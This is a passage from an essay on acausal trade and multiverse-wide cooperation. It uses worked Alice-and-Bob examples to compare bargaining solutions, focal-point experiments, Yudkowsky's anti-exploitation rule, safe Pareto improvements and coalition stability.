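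*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) used a task that is more like bargaining than choosing a letter is. Two players see discs, each worth some money, on a tabletop where each player has a base on one side. They claim discs without seeing each other's claims, and if both claim the same disc, neither gets anything. When one disc is nearer to each base, the obvious solution is for each player to take the disc nearer their own. The table gives the share of the available money that pairs could expect to get with two discs.

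| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | Both discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

People used the cue even when it favoured one of them. With discs worth £6 and £5, 76% of the players on the left and 78% of those on the right claimed the nearer disc. But the cue's benefit shrank as the gap between the discs' values grew, and at £10 and £1 it was too small to be statistically significant. Alice and Bob also have a lot to disagree about, so a cue like this may not help them much.

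Alice also has to guess Bob's payoffs. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) hid some of the disc values to test whether people follow the cue more willingly when they can't see the conflict. Players who knew only their own values claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew all the values. They also let their own values influence their claims, though this couldn't help them coordinate. More encouragingly, the 2020 survey reports that two people deciding together follow such cues more often than one person deciding alone, and a civilisation would presumably decide as a group.

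In all these games, a player who expects the other to follow the cue does best by following it too. Alice isn't in that position, since keeping everything is best for her whatever Bob does. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) comes closer to her problem with a version in which the players settle each disc separately. A player gets every disc that only she claims, and if both claim the same disc, they lose only that one. Claiming everything is never worse than any other choice, but if both players do it, they both get nothing.

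The 100 participants, from the University of East Anglia, each played 24 such games. Between 35% and 63% claimed everything, depending on the game, and the figure exceeded half in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that would have divided the money as evenly as possible. The paper explains this by team reasoning, in which a player asks "What is it best for us to do?" rather than what is best for her given what the other player will do. This question is close to Hofstadter's, and many participants seem to have asked it without coaching.

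The cue added little here. Pairs could expect about 43% of the money with the cue and 40% without it. Although the paper is recent, the researchers collected its data at the same time as the 2013 data and from the same pool of people, so it is not an independent replication. The paper cites a 2020 replication of the 2013 result.

### Equal shares of what?

Bargaining rules depend on payoffs, so evidence about how people respond to payoffs is more relevant to Treutlein's claim than evidence about letters and landmarks. The most common finding is that people like equal splits. The ultimatum game is the single take-it-or-leave-it offer from Usher's argument, played with real people. Offers often average 40% to 50% of the money, and the most common offer is often half. Responders often reject offers below 20%, even though rejecting leaves both players with nothing. People may behave this way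 because they dislike unequal outcomes or want to punish someone who makes a mean offer, not because an equal split is a focal point.

It also leaves open what they want to equalise. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tested this in 1979 by having two people bargain over 100 points. Each point gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the players should split the points equally whatever the prizes are, because a larger prize only rescales a player's utility.

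Suppose one prize is $20 and the other is $5. With 50 points each, the players can expect $10 and $2.50. To equalise the money, the player with the larger prize would take 20 points and the other 80, and both could expect $4. Roth and Malouf found that players were especially likely to split the points equally when each knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised the expected money instead, which violates the requirement that rescaling changes nothing.

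In a later version, the players knew the prizes only in chips, and they tended to equalise chips. In another, agreements moved towards equal money only if the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. Which principle the players chose therefore seems to have depended partly on whether the player it helped knew enough to propose it.

We can apply this to Alice and Bob in two ways. They have no common currency, so they resemble the players who couldn't compare prizes, and those players tended towards Nash's answer. But those players also had points to divide, and the others had chips. People seem to equalise whatever both sides can count, which for Alice and Bob means units of resource.

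If Alice and Bob insist on giving each other equal amounts, their best swap is 2.5 units each. Bob then gets 4.47, while Alice gets 10 and gains nothing. They reach the same result if they decide that each person's goals should receive as many units in total as that person owns. If they pool the fifteen units and spend half on each person's goals, Alice ends up with 7.5 and would have done better alone. All three rules are at least as simple as maximising a product, and they come naturally to anyone who thinks about the units before the gains.

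An experiment that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden reported in 1992 shows how unequal ownership can divide people over how much to demand. Two players held four aces between them, worth £10 only as a set, and each demanded a share without consulting the other. When each held two aces, 95% demanded £5. Of the players with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50, in proportion to their contribution. Of those with three aces, 52% demanded £5, only 12% demanded the proportional £7.50, and 24% demanded £6, which is between the equal and proportional shares.

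Not everyone follows even the rule that nothing should be wasted. In a 2016 experiment by Zoe Bett and colleagues, two players had to choose the same division, either 7 and 6 or 6 each. The first division is better for one player and no worse for the other, but 40% of the players in each role chose the equal one.

Culture also affects which option people choose. In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave players in the United States and India three options to match on. One gave both players the same amount, and the other two each favoured one player. Without any prompt, players most often chose the equal option. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt that drew attention to one of the unequal options, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt for the equal one.

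### Evolution and reflection

Someone who expects convergence could accept all of this and still argue that deeper forces, such as evolution, would lead different civilisations to similar norms. The economist Ken Binmore argues that human ideas of fairness evolved because they let people choose among the many ways of sharing without fighting over each one. Any cooperative species would face the same problem, and a species of loners would be less likely to build a civilisation.

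This makes it plausible that others have some norm of fairness, but gives much less reason to think they share ours. When two parties are in identical positions, nearly every rule gives them equal shares, so evolution could produce equal sharing in many worlds without favouring any particular rule for unequal parties. Binmore himself thinks the standard people use to compare one person's gain with another's comes from their culture's history. Bargaining experiments by Roth and Françoise Schoumaker in 1983 and by Binmore and colleagues in 1993 found that once experimenters had steered players towards one outcome, the effect could persist. Two worlds with different early accidents could therefore have different stable norms.

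Reflection is more promising, because some arguments for a rule don't depend on anyone's history. Binmore has discussed one example, the smoothed Nash demand game. Each player names the gain they want without seeing the other's demand, and both are slightly unsure how much there is to share. If you ask for 1% more, you get 1% more when the demands are compatible, but they are less likely to be compatible. Your expected gain is highest when asking for a further 1% would lower that chance by 1%, and the same is true for the other player.

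At that point, raising either demand by 1% is equally risky. When the uncertainty is small, this can happen only near the outcome where 1% more for one player means 1% less for the other, which is the Nash solution. Anyone anywhere could work this out, but Alice and Bob are not playing this game, because nothing automatically cancels the deal when their plans are incompatible. They would also have to agree on the default from which to measure their gains.

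People who have reflected on how to bargain fairly disagree, even though they belong to one species and could read each other's work. Their disagreement is the best evidence about where reflection leads. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining between rational people, and for two parties his principle gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, and Armstrong used equal gains. Diffractor's ROSE value appeared in 2022, after Treutlein had written that the most plausible and accessible solutions had probably been found.

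Knowing several famous rules could even make it harder for agents to agree on one. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, asked people to match on one item from a list. Given two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, most chose the city because it was the odd one out. But when a list included prominent items, people no longer coordinated on the odd one out. Agents who know the other rules well may similarly fail to coordinate on a rule that stands out because it is unlike the rest.

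Hofstadter describes another way thinking harder can hurt, in a dilemma invented by his friend Bob Wolf. Each of twenty former classmates can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile if you think there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will too, so each of them has to be about 89% reliable. You may trust them that much at first. Then you notice a small doubt of your own, and realize that the others must have it too and must also have noticed this. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt, and he thought quicker thinkers would succumb to it sooner.

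### How much this tells Alice

The experimental subjects were all human, usually shared a language and a currency, and often attended the same university. Their successes with heads and nearby discs are therefore almost no evidence of what agents who may share only mathematics with us would do. Their failures are more informative, because if classmates can't coordinate when ten cents are at stake, strangers in different universes have no obvious advantage over them.

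Acausal traders do have some less obvious advantages over the experimental subjects. Most of the subjects had minutes to think about an unfamiliar game, while anyone who attempts acausal trade has probably thought about fairness for a long time. The partners Alice cares about also make decisions as she does, so they may share more of her sense of what is natural than a random alien would. And a near miss can still benefit both traders, whereas in most of the experiments it paid nothing. If Alice uses the Nash solution while Bob takes the midpoint of the range of deals they would both accept, he sets x at 1.875 instead of 1.846. Alice still gets 11.28 and Bob gets 3.86, almost exactly what they would have had if they had agreed.

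It seems reasonable for Alice to expect a partner like Bob to rule out deals that leave someone worse off and to treat parties in identical positions alike. She has much less reason to be confident about how he would treat parties whose resources and returns differ, as theirs do.

Her doubt about this also belongs in the discount she applies to the whole deal. If she puts each of the three factors already in that discount at 0.9, they multiply to 0.73. To reach the 0.59 that the Nash deal requires, she would then have to be about 81% sure that Bob has the same deal in mind. In the tacit experiments above where one side stood to get more, no option attracted more than 78% of players overall. The 81% threshold is somewhat too strict, because it assumes that she gets nothing if Bob uses any other rule, but he would still give her something if he had a slightly different number in mind.

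## Dealing with a partner whose idea of fairness differs

Suppose Alice and Bob both take part but disagree as widely as they can about which of the efficient deals that harm neither of them is fair. Alice chooses the deal that is best for her, in which each universe spends 1.25 units on Bob's goals, and Bob chooses the one that is best for him, in which each universe spends 2.5 units on them.

### What a mismatch costs

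Alice moves 1.25 units to Bob's goals. Bob keeps 2.5 units and moves the other 2.5 to hers. Alice ends at 10 − 1.25 + 2.5 = 11.25, and Bob at √2.5 + √5, or about 3.82. If both had used the Nash solution, they would have ended at 11.31 and 3.84, so each loses only about 4% of their gain to the mismatch. Here each gives less than the other hoped for. If both had been too generous instead, with Alice giving 2.5 and Bob keeping 1.25, their utilities would have been exactly the same.

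In a demand game, where incompatible demands leave both players with no gain, the same disagreement would do much more harm. Alice would demand a gain of 2.5 and Bob a gain of 1.31, so they would stay at 10 and 3.16. This rule doesn't automatically apply to people in separate universes, but they can impose it on themselves by resolving to help only a partner who has chosen the same deal.

Straight-line frontiers create a different problem. In the earlier example with linear utilities, two people could aim for the same outcome and still miss it because one gave everything while the other gave half. Treutlein proves that this can't happen if the boundary of the set of reachable utilities has no straight stretches. Alice and Bob's frontier is curved, so once they agree on a point there, each knows how much to give. Even on a straight frontier, a symmetric choice, such as each giving half, might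 stand out.

### Why tolerance invites greed

Alice could follow her own rule and let Bob follow his, since they lost so little from the mismatch, but this gives both of them a reason to adopt a greedier rule.

Suppose Alice considers switching from the Nash solution to her favourite deal. She would save 0.60 units whatever Bob does. If Bob also switched to his favourite deal, she would lose 0.65 units, because he would send her 2.5 instead of 3.15. By the earlier rule for decision links, switching is a mistake only if it makes Bob at least 91 percentage points more likely to switch. Bob's threshold is 92 points. Alice needed a gap of only 59 points to make the Nash deal worthwhile, so a link that is strong enough to make them trade may still be too weak to make them trade fairly.

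Bob is even easier to exploit if he accepts any deal that leaves him no worse off, as in the commitment race where Alice settled on x = 1.3.

### Refusing just enough

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests a way to cooperate with people who honestly disagree about what is fair, without rewarding greed. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds by agents who can read each other's code. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 12, and if both defect throughout, each gets 8. Suppose the other agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. Yudkowsky thinks you should obviously refuse, even though 9 is better than 8. If you would accept, anyone who can read your code will offer you only this deal.

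Suppose the other agent sincerely believes that a fair deal gives you 11 and itself 13. If you accept that deal, you give others a reason to skew their own ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent, because it then gets less than the 12 it would get under your idea of fairness. It can accept too, because you get less than the 11 it thinks you deserve, and both of you do better than 8. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if both sides do worse than in the deal you consider fair.

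To apply the principle, each side makes a list that starts with its own fair outcome. Every further entry is worse for both sides and increasingly unfair to the side making the list. Yours might begin with 100 each, then 98 for you and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. If the lists meet, the two sides settle there. Otherwise they have no deal. You do worse against a given opponent if you start from a more selfish idea of fairness, and worse on average against exploiters if you start from a looser one. Yudkowsky adds that you have to consider what the other side can get elsewhere. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize him if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

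Later discussions on LessWrong use a probability instead of a list. Suppose you think $10 each is fair, but the other side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $15 for itself and $4 for you. You should accept with a probability just under 10/15, or two-thirds. If you accept 66% of the time, the other side can expect $9.90, slightly less than the $10 from a fair offer. You can expect $2.64, so deterring the unfair offer costs you $1.36 compared with always accepting. In general, if the other side's fair share is Y and it asks for a larger amount Y′, you accept with a probability slightly below Y/Y′.

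A much lower probability would deter more strongly, but it would also waste more when the disagreement is honest. Armstrong, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, proposed removing the penalty altogether. Each side would get the share that the other considers fair for it. In the four-round game, you would get 11 and the other agent 12. In the dollar example, you would get $4 and the other side $10, which is better for both than $2.64 and $9.90. A lottery can produce these dollar averages, with a 6/11 chance of the unfair deal, 2/11 of the fair one and 3/11 of no deal. Exaggerating your own claim gains you nothing, because your idea of fairness determines only what the other side gets.

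One commenter objected that you also lose nothing by it. Some agents, whom the commenter called pirates, might choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a tiny penalty would give these agents a reason not to.

Another comment discusses a population in which a few agents accept unfair deals. Without a penalty, even one such agent makes it worthwhile for everybody else to demand more, and two agents who both demand more destroy a lot of value when they meet. In the dollar example, suppose 5% of people accept anything. To make the $15 demand unprofitable, the other 95% must then accept it less than 64.9% of the time, instead of less than 66.7%.

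### When nobody makes an offer

Alice has no offer to refuse, so she has to predict how much Bob will keep for himself and adjust what she gives. She doesn't need to randomise, because she can give him less instead of sometimes giving him nothing.

Suppose she considers the Nash deal fair, so Bob should get 3.84. If she predicts that he will keep more than 1.85 units, she reduces her help until his total is no higher than that. (To leave him with a small penalty, she would give slightly less than the table shows.)

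| Bob keeps | Alice gives | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Bob's utility if Alice always gave 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 2.50 | 1.29 | 11.21 | 3.84 | 4.16 |
| 4.00 | 0.51 | 10.49 | 3.84 | 4.75 |

Bob no longer gains by keeping more, and Alice loses only 0.10 if he keeps 2.5. If she expects him to keep more than about 4.7 units, she would end up below 10 even with her reduced help, so she gives nothing.

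Bob may have the same policy but a different idea of fairness. Suppose he considers equal gains fair, which means Alice should get no more than 10.89. Their policies are consistent with each other if Alice gives 0.81 units and Bob gives 1.71. She then gets 10.89 and he gets 3.84, so each receives what the other considers fair, as in Armstrong's proposal. If each had followed their own rule, they would have got 11.10 and 3.95. Guarding against exploitation therefore leaves Alice about 0.2 worse off and Bob about 0.1 worse off, even though neither was trying to exploit the other.

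It also brings back the risk of mismatched contributions, because the outcome is no longer on the frontier and Treutlein's result doesn't apply. Alice and Bob would also get these utilities if she gave 3.29 units and he kept 0.81. If she followed the first version and he followed the second, he would end up with 2.55, below his selfish 3.16.

In return, the policy greatly reduces the temptation to be greedy. If Bob also sets a limit for Alice, she gains nothing by setting his below his fair share, even though he will have to adapt to whatever limit she sets. If he reasons at all as she does, lowering his limit is also evidence that he is lowering hers. So even a weak link between their reasoning gives her a reason to be fair, whereas she needed a gap of 91 points when both simply followed their own rules.

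DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that fair demands backed by proportionate refusals solve the problem. Such a policy deters Bob only if he predicts it and chooses the best response. Alice won't let her demand depend on his, because that would make her exploitable, and Bob may refuse to respond to hers for the same reason. He might also expect a fixed demand to be worthwhile because enough agents will give in to it.

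The policy would also work if nearly all capable agents adopted it. DiGiovanni finds this implausible even if the agents share a decision theory, because they could still model the problem differently or notice different evidence about one another. There is also no single most effective way to bargain, since what works depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Agents with different past opponents could therefore learn different methods.

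He also thinks an agent might refuse to use Yudkowsky's lists. Suppose one AI system is confident that another will back down to avoid a damaging conflict. If the first agrees to use the lists, the second knows that disagreement has become less dangerous and may demand more. The first therefore does better by refusing. The second could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the lists.

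### Declaring a set of fair outcomes

The post *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. Each player declares a set of outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited. The post calls these outcomes fair, although she may be happy to exploit others. The procedure keeps only the outcomes that appear in every player's set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them.

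The sets might not overlap, so the post restricts which sets players can declare. Whatever the others do, a player must have at least one response that she considers fair. If she considers two responses fair, she must also accept any mixture of them. And her fair responses can't jump when the others change their behaviour slightly. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees that the sets overlap. The post argues that these restrictions are natural for agents with something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult it themselves.

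The post gives three examples, all in a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each player chooses how often to cooperate.

- Both players feel exploited if the other gets more. Neither will cooperate more often than the other, so only outcomes in which they cooperate equally often are fair to both. The best of these is for both always to cooperate, which gives them 1 each.
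- Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. It would then get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other lose a further 0.1. Both end up cooperating about 77% of the time and getting 0.77 each. Without the penalty, they would get 0.8 each.
- The first player refuses to cooperate more often than the second, who always cooperates and considers any such outcome fair. The first can then do anything from always cooperating, which gives each of them 1, to always defecting, which gives him 2 and the other −1. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal within the overlap.

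In the last example, the procedure picks one of the outcomes arbitrarily, so it doesn't protect someone whose idea of fairness permits exploitation. An arbitrary choice also wouldn't help Alice and Bob unless they both made the same one.

A commenter asked whether players could use degrees of fairness instead of judging each outcome fair or unfair, and the reply was that it was hard to see how. The commenter also suggested applying everyone's standards again to the remaining Pareto-optimal outcomes, and repeating this until nothing changed. That fails because players can exclude outcomes through their choice of action at first, but not after the procedure has narrowed the options to the Pareto frontier.

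### Making disagreement less costly

Another approach is to limit the damage if demands clash. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, they may be locked into a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

Agents with different ideas of fairness could agree beforehand to make the same demands they otherwise would, but to settle any clash by simulating a war and honouring the result. None of them would have to accept another's idea of fairness. This agreement is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were.

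Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea of surrogate goals to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. He suggested that an agent could give its successor an extra goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Anyone making threats would then target the extra goal, and carrying out the threats wouldn't damage what the first agent cared about. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a more general theory in 2022.

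*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which is always worse for her than swerving. In each pair of payoffs, the first player's is listed first.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
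| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Each player may expect to dare while the other swerves, and so reject any compromise that gives them less than 5. But they can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal the papers together, and then act according to a table of instructions. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", they play the outcome worth 8 and 0, and the first pays the second 3. The agreement turns the game into this one:

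| | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This only changes the scale, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should play the same way. But no outcome is worse for either player. When both write "dare", they use a lottery with a 5/12 chance of really daring and a 7/12 chance of both swerving, so they lose 2 on average instead of 9. The players can sign this agreement without settling who would have won.

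The improvement depends on the option to concede, which raises the largest possible total payoff from 6 to 8. If two outcomes of ordinary play are already efficient, neither can change without making someone worse off. This fixes each player's scale at two points, so no other payoff can change either. Alice and Bob face this obstacle because their deals are already efficient whenever their ideas of fairness match.

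They could still improve only the outcomes in which their demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that do this through renegotiation, in which both programs replace a bad outcome with one that is better for both. If all players use the right programs, each gets at least as much as in the trade they like least, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. DiGiovanni's agenda describes this as nobody doing worse than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands. If Alice demands the Nash deal and Bob demands equal gains, conceding would give her 10.89 and him 3.84, the same outcome as under Armstrong's proposal.

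An arrangement that makes failure less harmful can encourage people to risk it, much as insurance can make them careless. An agent might therefore join only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its partner joins. The stricter one also rules out demanding more because it expects the partner to join. An agent would violate the stricter version if it demanded 60% in both cases because it expected the partner to join, but would have demanded only 50% had it known otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter version is necessary.

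Agents might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original disagreement. DiGiovanni adds that one algorithm in the 2025 paper needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so other agents could exploit it.

Verification is the harder problem for Alice and Bob, because the renegotiation results assume that each side can check how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for improvements that need only commitments others can check afterwards, but agents in separate universes can't check each other's commitments even then. Alice would have to predict that Bob had adopted the same fallback she had. The effort may not be worthwhile if failure only means that both act selfishly, but it could matter much more to agents who had committed to punishing each other.

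### How much Alice has to know about Bob

All these methods require some knowledge of what Bob wants. In ordinary bargaining, he could lie about it to get a better deal. The only rules that give nobody a reason to lie are lotteries over rules in which one party dictates and rules that allow only two outcomes. In acausal trade, Bob can't lie to Alice because he can't tell her anything, but she can easily be wrong about what he wants.

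Suppose Alice uses the Nash solution but thinks Bob owns six units instead of five. She gives 2.22 units instead of 1.85 and ends up with 10.94, so she loses 28% of her gain. He gets 4.03. Treutlein notes that small changes to the problem change the Nash solution only slightly, but a civilisation's resources are hard to guess to within a fifth. Alice might also need to know Bob's history, because an agent could try to get a better deal by changing its own goals or building a successor with different ones. To remove that incentive, others would have to treat the agent as though it still had its original goals.

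The policy of reducing help also requires Alice to recognise greed. Suppose fair Bobs keep 1.85 units and greedy ones keep 2.5, and she recognises only half of the greedy ones. Those she misses get 4.16. To bring the average for greedy Bobs down to 3.84, she has to hold the ones she recognises to 3.53 by giving them 0.84 units instead of 1.29. If she recognises fewer than about 16% of them, greedy Bobs do better on average than fair ones even if she gives nothing to those she recognises.

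Alice doesn't need to know whether a greedy Bob is sincere, because he gains nothing from his demand either way. But a Bob who sincerely believes in a rule that happens to favour him may keep it even if she penalises it, since he thinks she is the one being unfair. Reducing her help is then worthwhile only if it deters enough other Bobs who would otherwise be greedy on purpose. If Alice doubts that her partners can predict her well enough to be deterred, it seems better for her to follow a moderate rule and tolerate small differences.

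## Carrying out a deal among many parties

If Alice and Bob both settle on the Nash deal, they can carry it out by each maximising the same sum in their own universe: Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's. Alice then gives 1.85 units and Bob gives 3.15. The same method works with a thousand kinds of partner. Each agent maximises a weighted sum of every kind's utility in her own universe.

### The same weights for everyone

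In an earlier example, Alice and Bob wasted a unit when they used different weights. Treutlein's theorem extends this result to any number of parties with additive utilities and smooth frontiers.

If every party maximises the weighted total for its own world, using the same positive weights, no change could help someone without hurting someone else. Utilities are additive, so the weighted total for the whole population is the sum of the totals for each world, and maximising each one maximises the sum. A change that helped someone and hurt nobody would increase the sum further, which is impossible.

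Parties with different weights stop at different exchange rates on smooth frontiers, which leaves room for swaps like those Alice and Bob made earlier.

Oesterheld argues that an agent who counts her own goals double defeats her own purpose, because agents who reason as she does will do the same. Suppose two agents in mirror-image positions can each keep 10 or give the other 12. With equal weights, both give and both get 12. If each counts her own goals double, keeping counts as 20 and giving as 12, so both keep 10. In 2017 Oesterheld was moderately confident that every biased compromise is wasteful but had no proof. Treutlein's theorem proves this for smooth frontiers.

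Partners whose utilities get equal weight can still influence an agent's choices unequally. If she has little idea what one kind of partner wants, that partner's utility will seldom affect what she does, however much weight she gives it.

With linear returns, the weights don't always determine who gets what. Suppose three people are sharing strawberry and vanilla cake, and each person values every additional slice of a flavour as much as the first. Oesterheld points out that, unless there is an exact tie, maximizing the weighted sum gives each flavour entirely to one person, so somebody gets nothing. In a tie, different splits give the same weighted sum, so the three have to agree on amounts as well as weights.

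### Learning more after the deal

Weights that were fair when the parties chose them can look unfair later. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which. The first values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Once in control, each can send one unit of cake to himself or 1.2 units to the other.

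Before they learn the flavour, their positions are symmetrical, so equal weights seem fair. Then the machine turns out to make vanilla. Under equal weights, the second agent keeps his unit and the first sends him 1.2 more. The second gets 4.4 units of utility and the first gets nothing, whereas if both had been selfish, the second would have got 2 and the first 1. If they now change the weights to count the first agent's utility double, each sends cake to the other, and the second gets 2.4 and the first 1.2.

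If both flavours were equally likely, each agent would average 2.2 by keeping the original weights, 1.8 by choosing new weights after learning the flavour, and 1.5 with no deal. They do best on average if they commit early and whoever loses out keeps to the deal. Oesterheld therefore warns that even investigating whether a compromise benefits you can be harmful if you haven't committed to it first.

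In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), Lukas Gloor is sceptical that people could do this. (MSR, short for multiverse-wide superrationality, is the older name for ECL.) He doubts that people would follow through after learning they were on the losing side, and he thinks few would start out truly ignorant of which side they'd be on. If I commit because I feel I'll be one of the winners, I can't expect someone without that feeling to commit too. Treutlein's model avoids the issue by treating ECL as a single decision that agents don't revisit after learning more.

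### Helping someone who can't help you

Barter between two people requires each to have something the other wants, but a deal among many parties does not. In Treutlein's simplest case, player 1 helps player 2, player 2 helps player 3, and player 3 helps player 1.

Suppose three players are in a ring, and each can give up 1 unit of utility to raise the next player's by 3 but can do nothing for the previous one. No two of them can make a deal, because one would only lose by it. If all three give, each ends up 2 units better off. They don't need to plan the ring or even know that they are in one. If each player weighs everyone's utility equally, she will give, because the other player gains 3 and she loses only 1.

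Each player's decision has to be correlated with the decision of the player who helps her. For player 1, giving is worthwhile if it raises the probability that player 3 gives by more than about 33 percentage points. Her choice doesn't need to be correlated with that of player 2, whom she helps. Oesterheld concludes that you should help cooperators who can't help you, because your choice may be correlated with the choices of agents who can help you but whom you can't help.

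Rings allow larger gains than paired trades but make it hard to notice someone who receives help and never gives any. Treutlein uses a group of three to show how such a player can break up a deal.

### When two of three would rather leave

Each cell in this table lists what players 1, 2 and 3 get from one player's action. A player's total is the sum of what she gets from all three actions.

| | Selfish | Helps players 1 and 2 | Helps everyone |
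|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | not possible |

If all three players are selfish, each gets 3. With that outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, so player 3 gains twice as much as either of the others. To reach this solution, players 1 and 2 put two-thirds of their effort into helping everyone and the rest into helping each other, while player 3 stays selfish and contributes nothing.

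Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by helping only each other, which would leave player 3 with the 3 she gets by acting selfishly. She can't offer them a better deal, because she would have to give up 3 units to give them half a unit each, and they would each have to give up 0.75 to compensate her.

An outcome is in the core if no subgroup could make its own deal that is better for all its members. The Nash solution here is outside the core, but 5, 5 and 3 is in it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem as the Nash solution. If it is based on each player's best possible outcome, it gives 4.5, 4.5 and 5, so players 1 and 2 would still rather make their own deal.

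In an acausal deal, players 1 and 2 "leave" by each choosing to help only the other and expecting the other to do the same. Treutlein thinks it plausible that agents would do this if it benefited them more. They would then have to agree on which of many possible subgroups to join, also without contact.

### When the selfish default rules out stability

In the first example, the problem comes from a player with little to offer. In Treutlein's second example, cooperation between two players harms the third.

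| | Selfish | Helps players 1 and 2 | Helps everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 5 | not possible | not possible |

Suppose players 1 and 2 each have a private goal and also share one. Player 3 happens to benefit when they pursue their private goals. If all three players are selfish, they get 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 help everyone, all three do better, with 6, 6 and 17. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing their shared goal, which leaves player 3 with 5.

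Player 3 won't accept less than 15 if she expects the others to be selfish without a deal. Players 1 and 2 won't accept a deal in which both get less than 8. No outcome meets both conditions and also gives players 1 and 2 at least the 5 they could each get alone, so the core is empty when outsiders are assumed to act selfishly. (Treutlein requires at least 8 for both players 1 and 2. By his definition it would be enough for one of them to get 8, but even that is impossible. If the other gets at least 5 and player 3 at least 15, the most either can have is about 7.1.)

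Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against the selfish default, which had seemed natural for Alice and Bob. Two people have no one else to make a side deal with, but in the three-player case, player 3's expectation of 15 depends on players 1 and 2 failing to cooperate with each other, which is odd if they can cooperate with her.

### A default that allows for side deals

What a subgroup can secure depends on how everyone else responds. One common definition of the core allows outsiders to do whatever is worst for the subgroup, including carrying out threats. Treutlein prefers a milder assumption, under which nobody harms anyone for the sake of it. Outsiders may form any groups and make any efficient deal within them, and the subgroup has to allow for whichever of these deals is worst for it.

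He proves that, under this assumption, a stable outcome always exists if utilities are additive across worlds, using a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. The idea is roughly that rival deals can be blended. If several overlapping groups each had a better deal for their members, everybody could divide their resources among the deals that include them. Because utilities are additive, the blend would give people at least as much as the rival deals would, so those deals can't all be better than anything the whole population could do together. Treutlein doesn't know what happens when some of the parties have values that aren't additive.

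He builds a new default, or no-deal outcome, from the same assumption. Each party's default is the best it can do alone if all the others make whichever efficient deals are worst for it. In the second example, this gives each player 5. Player 3's default falls from 15 to 5 because players 1 and 2 might cooperate and leave her out.

Every stable outcome is at least as good for everyone as this default, so unlike the selfish default, it never rules out stability. Treutlein says it leads to a stable bargaining solution, but his examples show that the Nash solution measured from it can still be unstable. In the first example, the new default is 3 for each player, the same as the selfish one, so the Nash solution is again 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. In the second, the Nash solution becomes 7, 7 and 11, but players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving.

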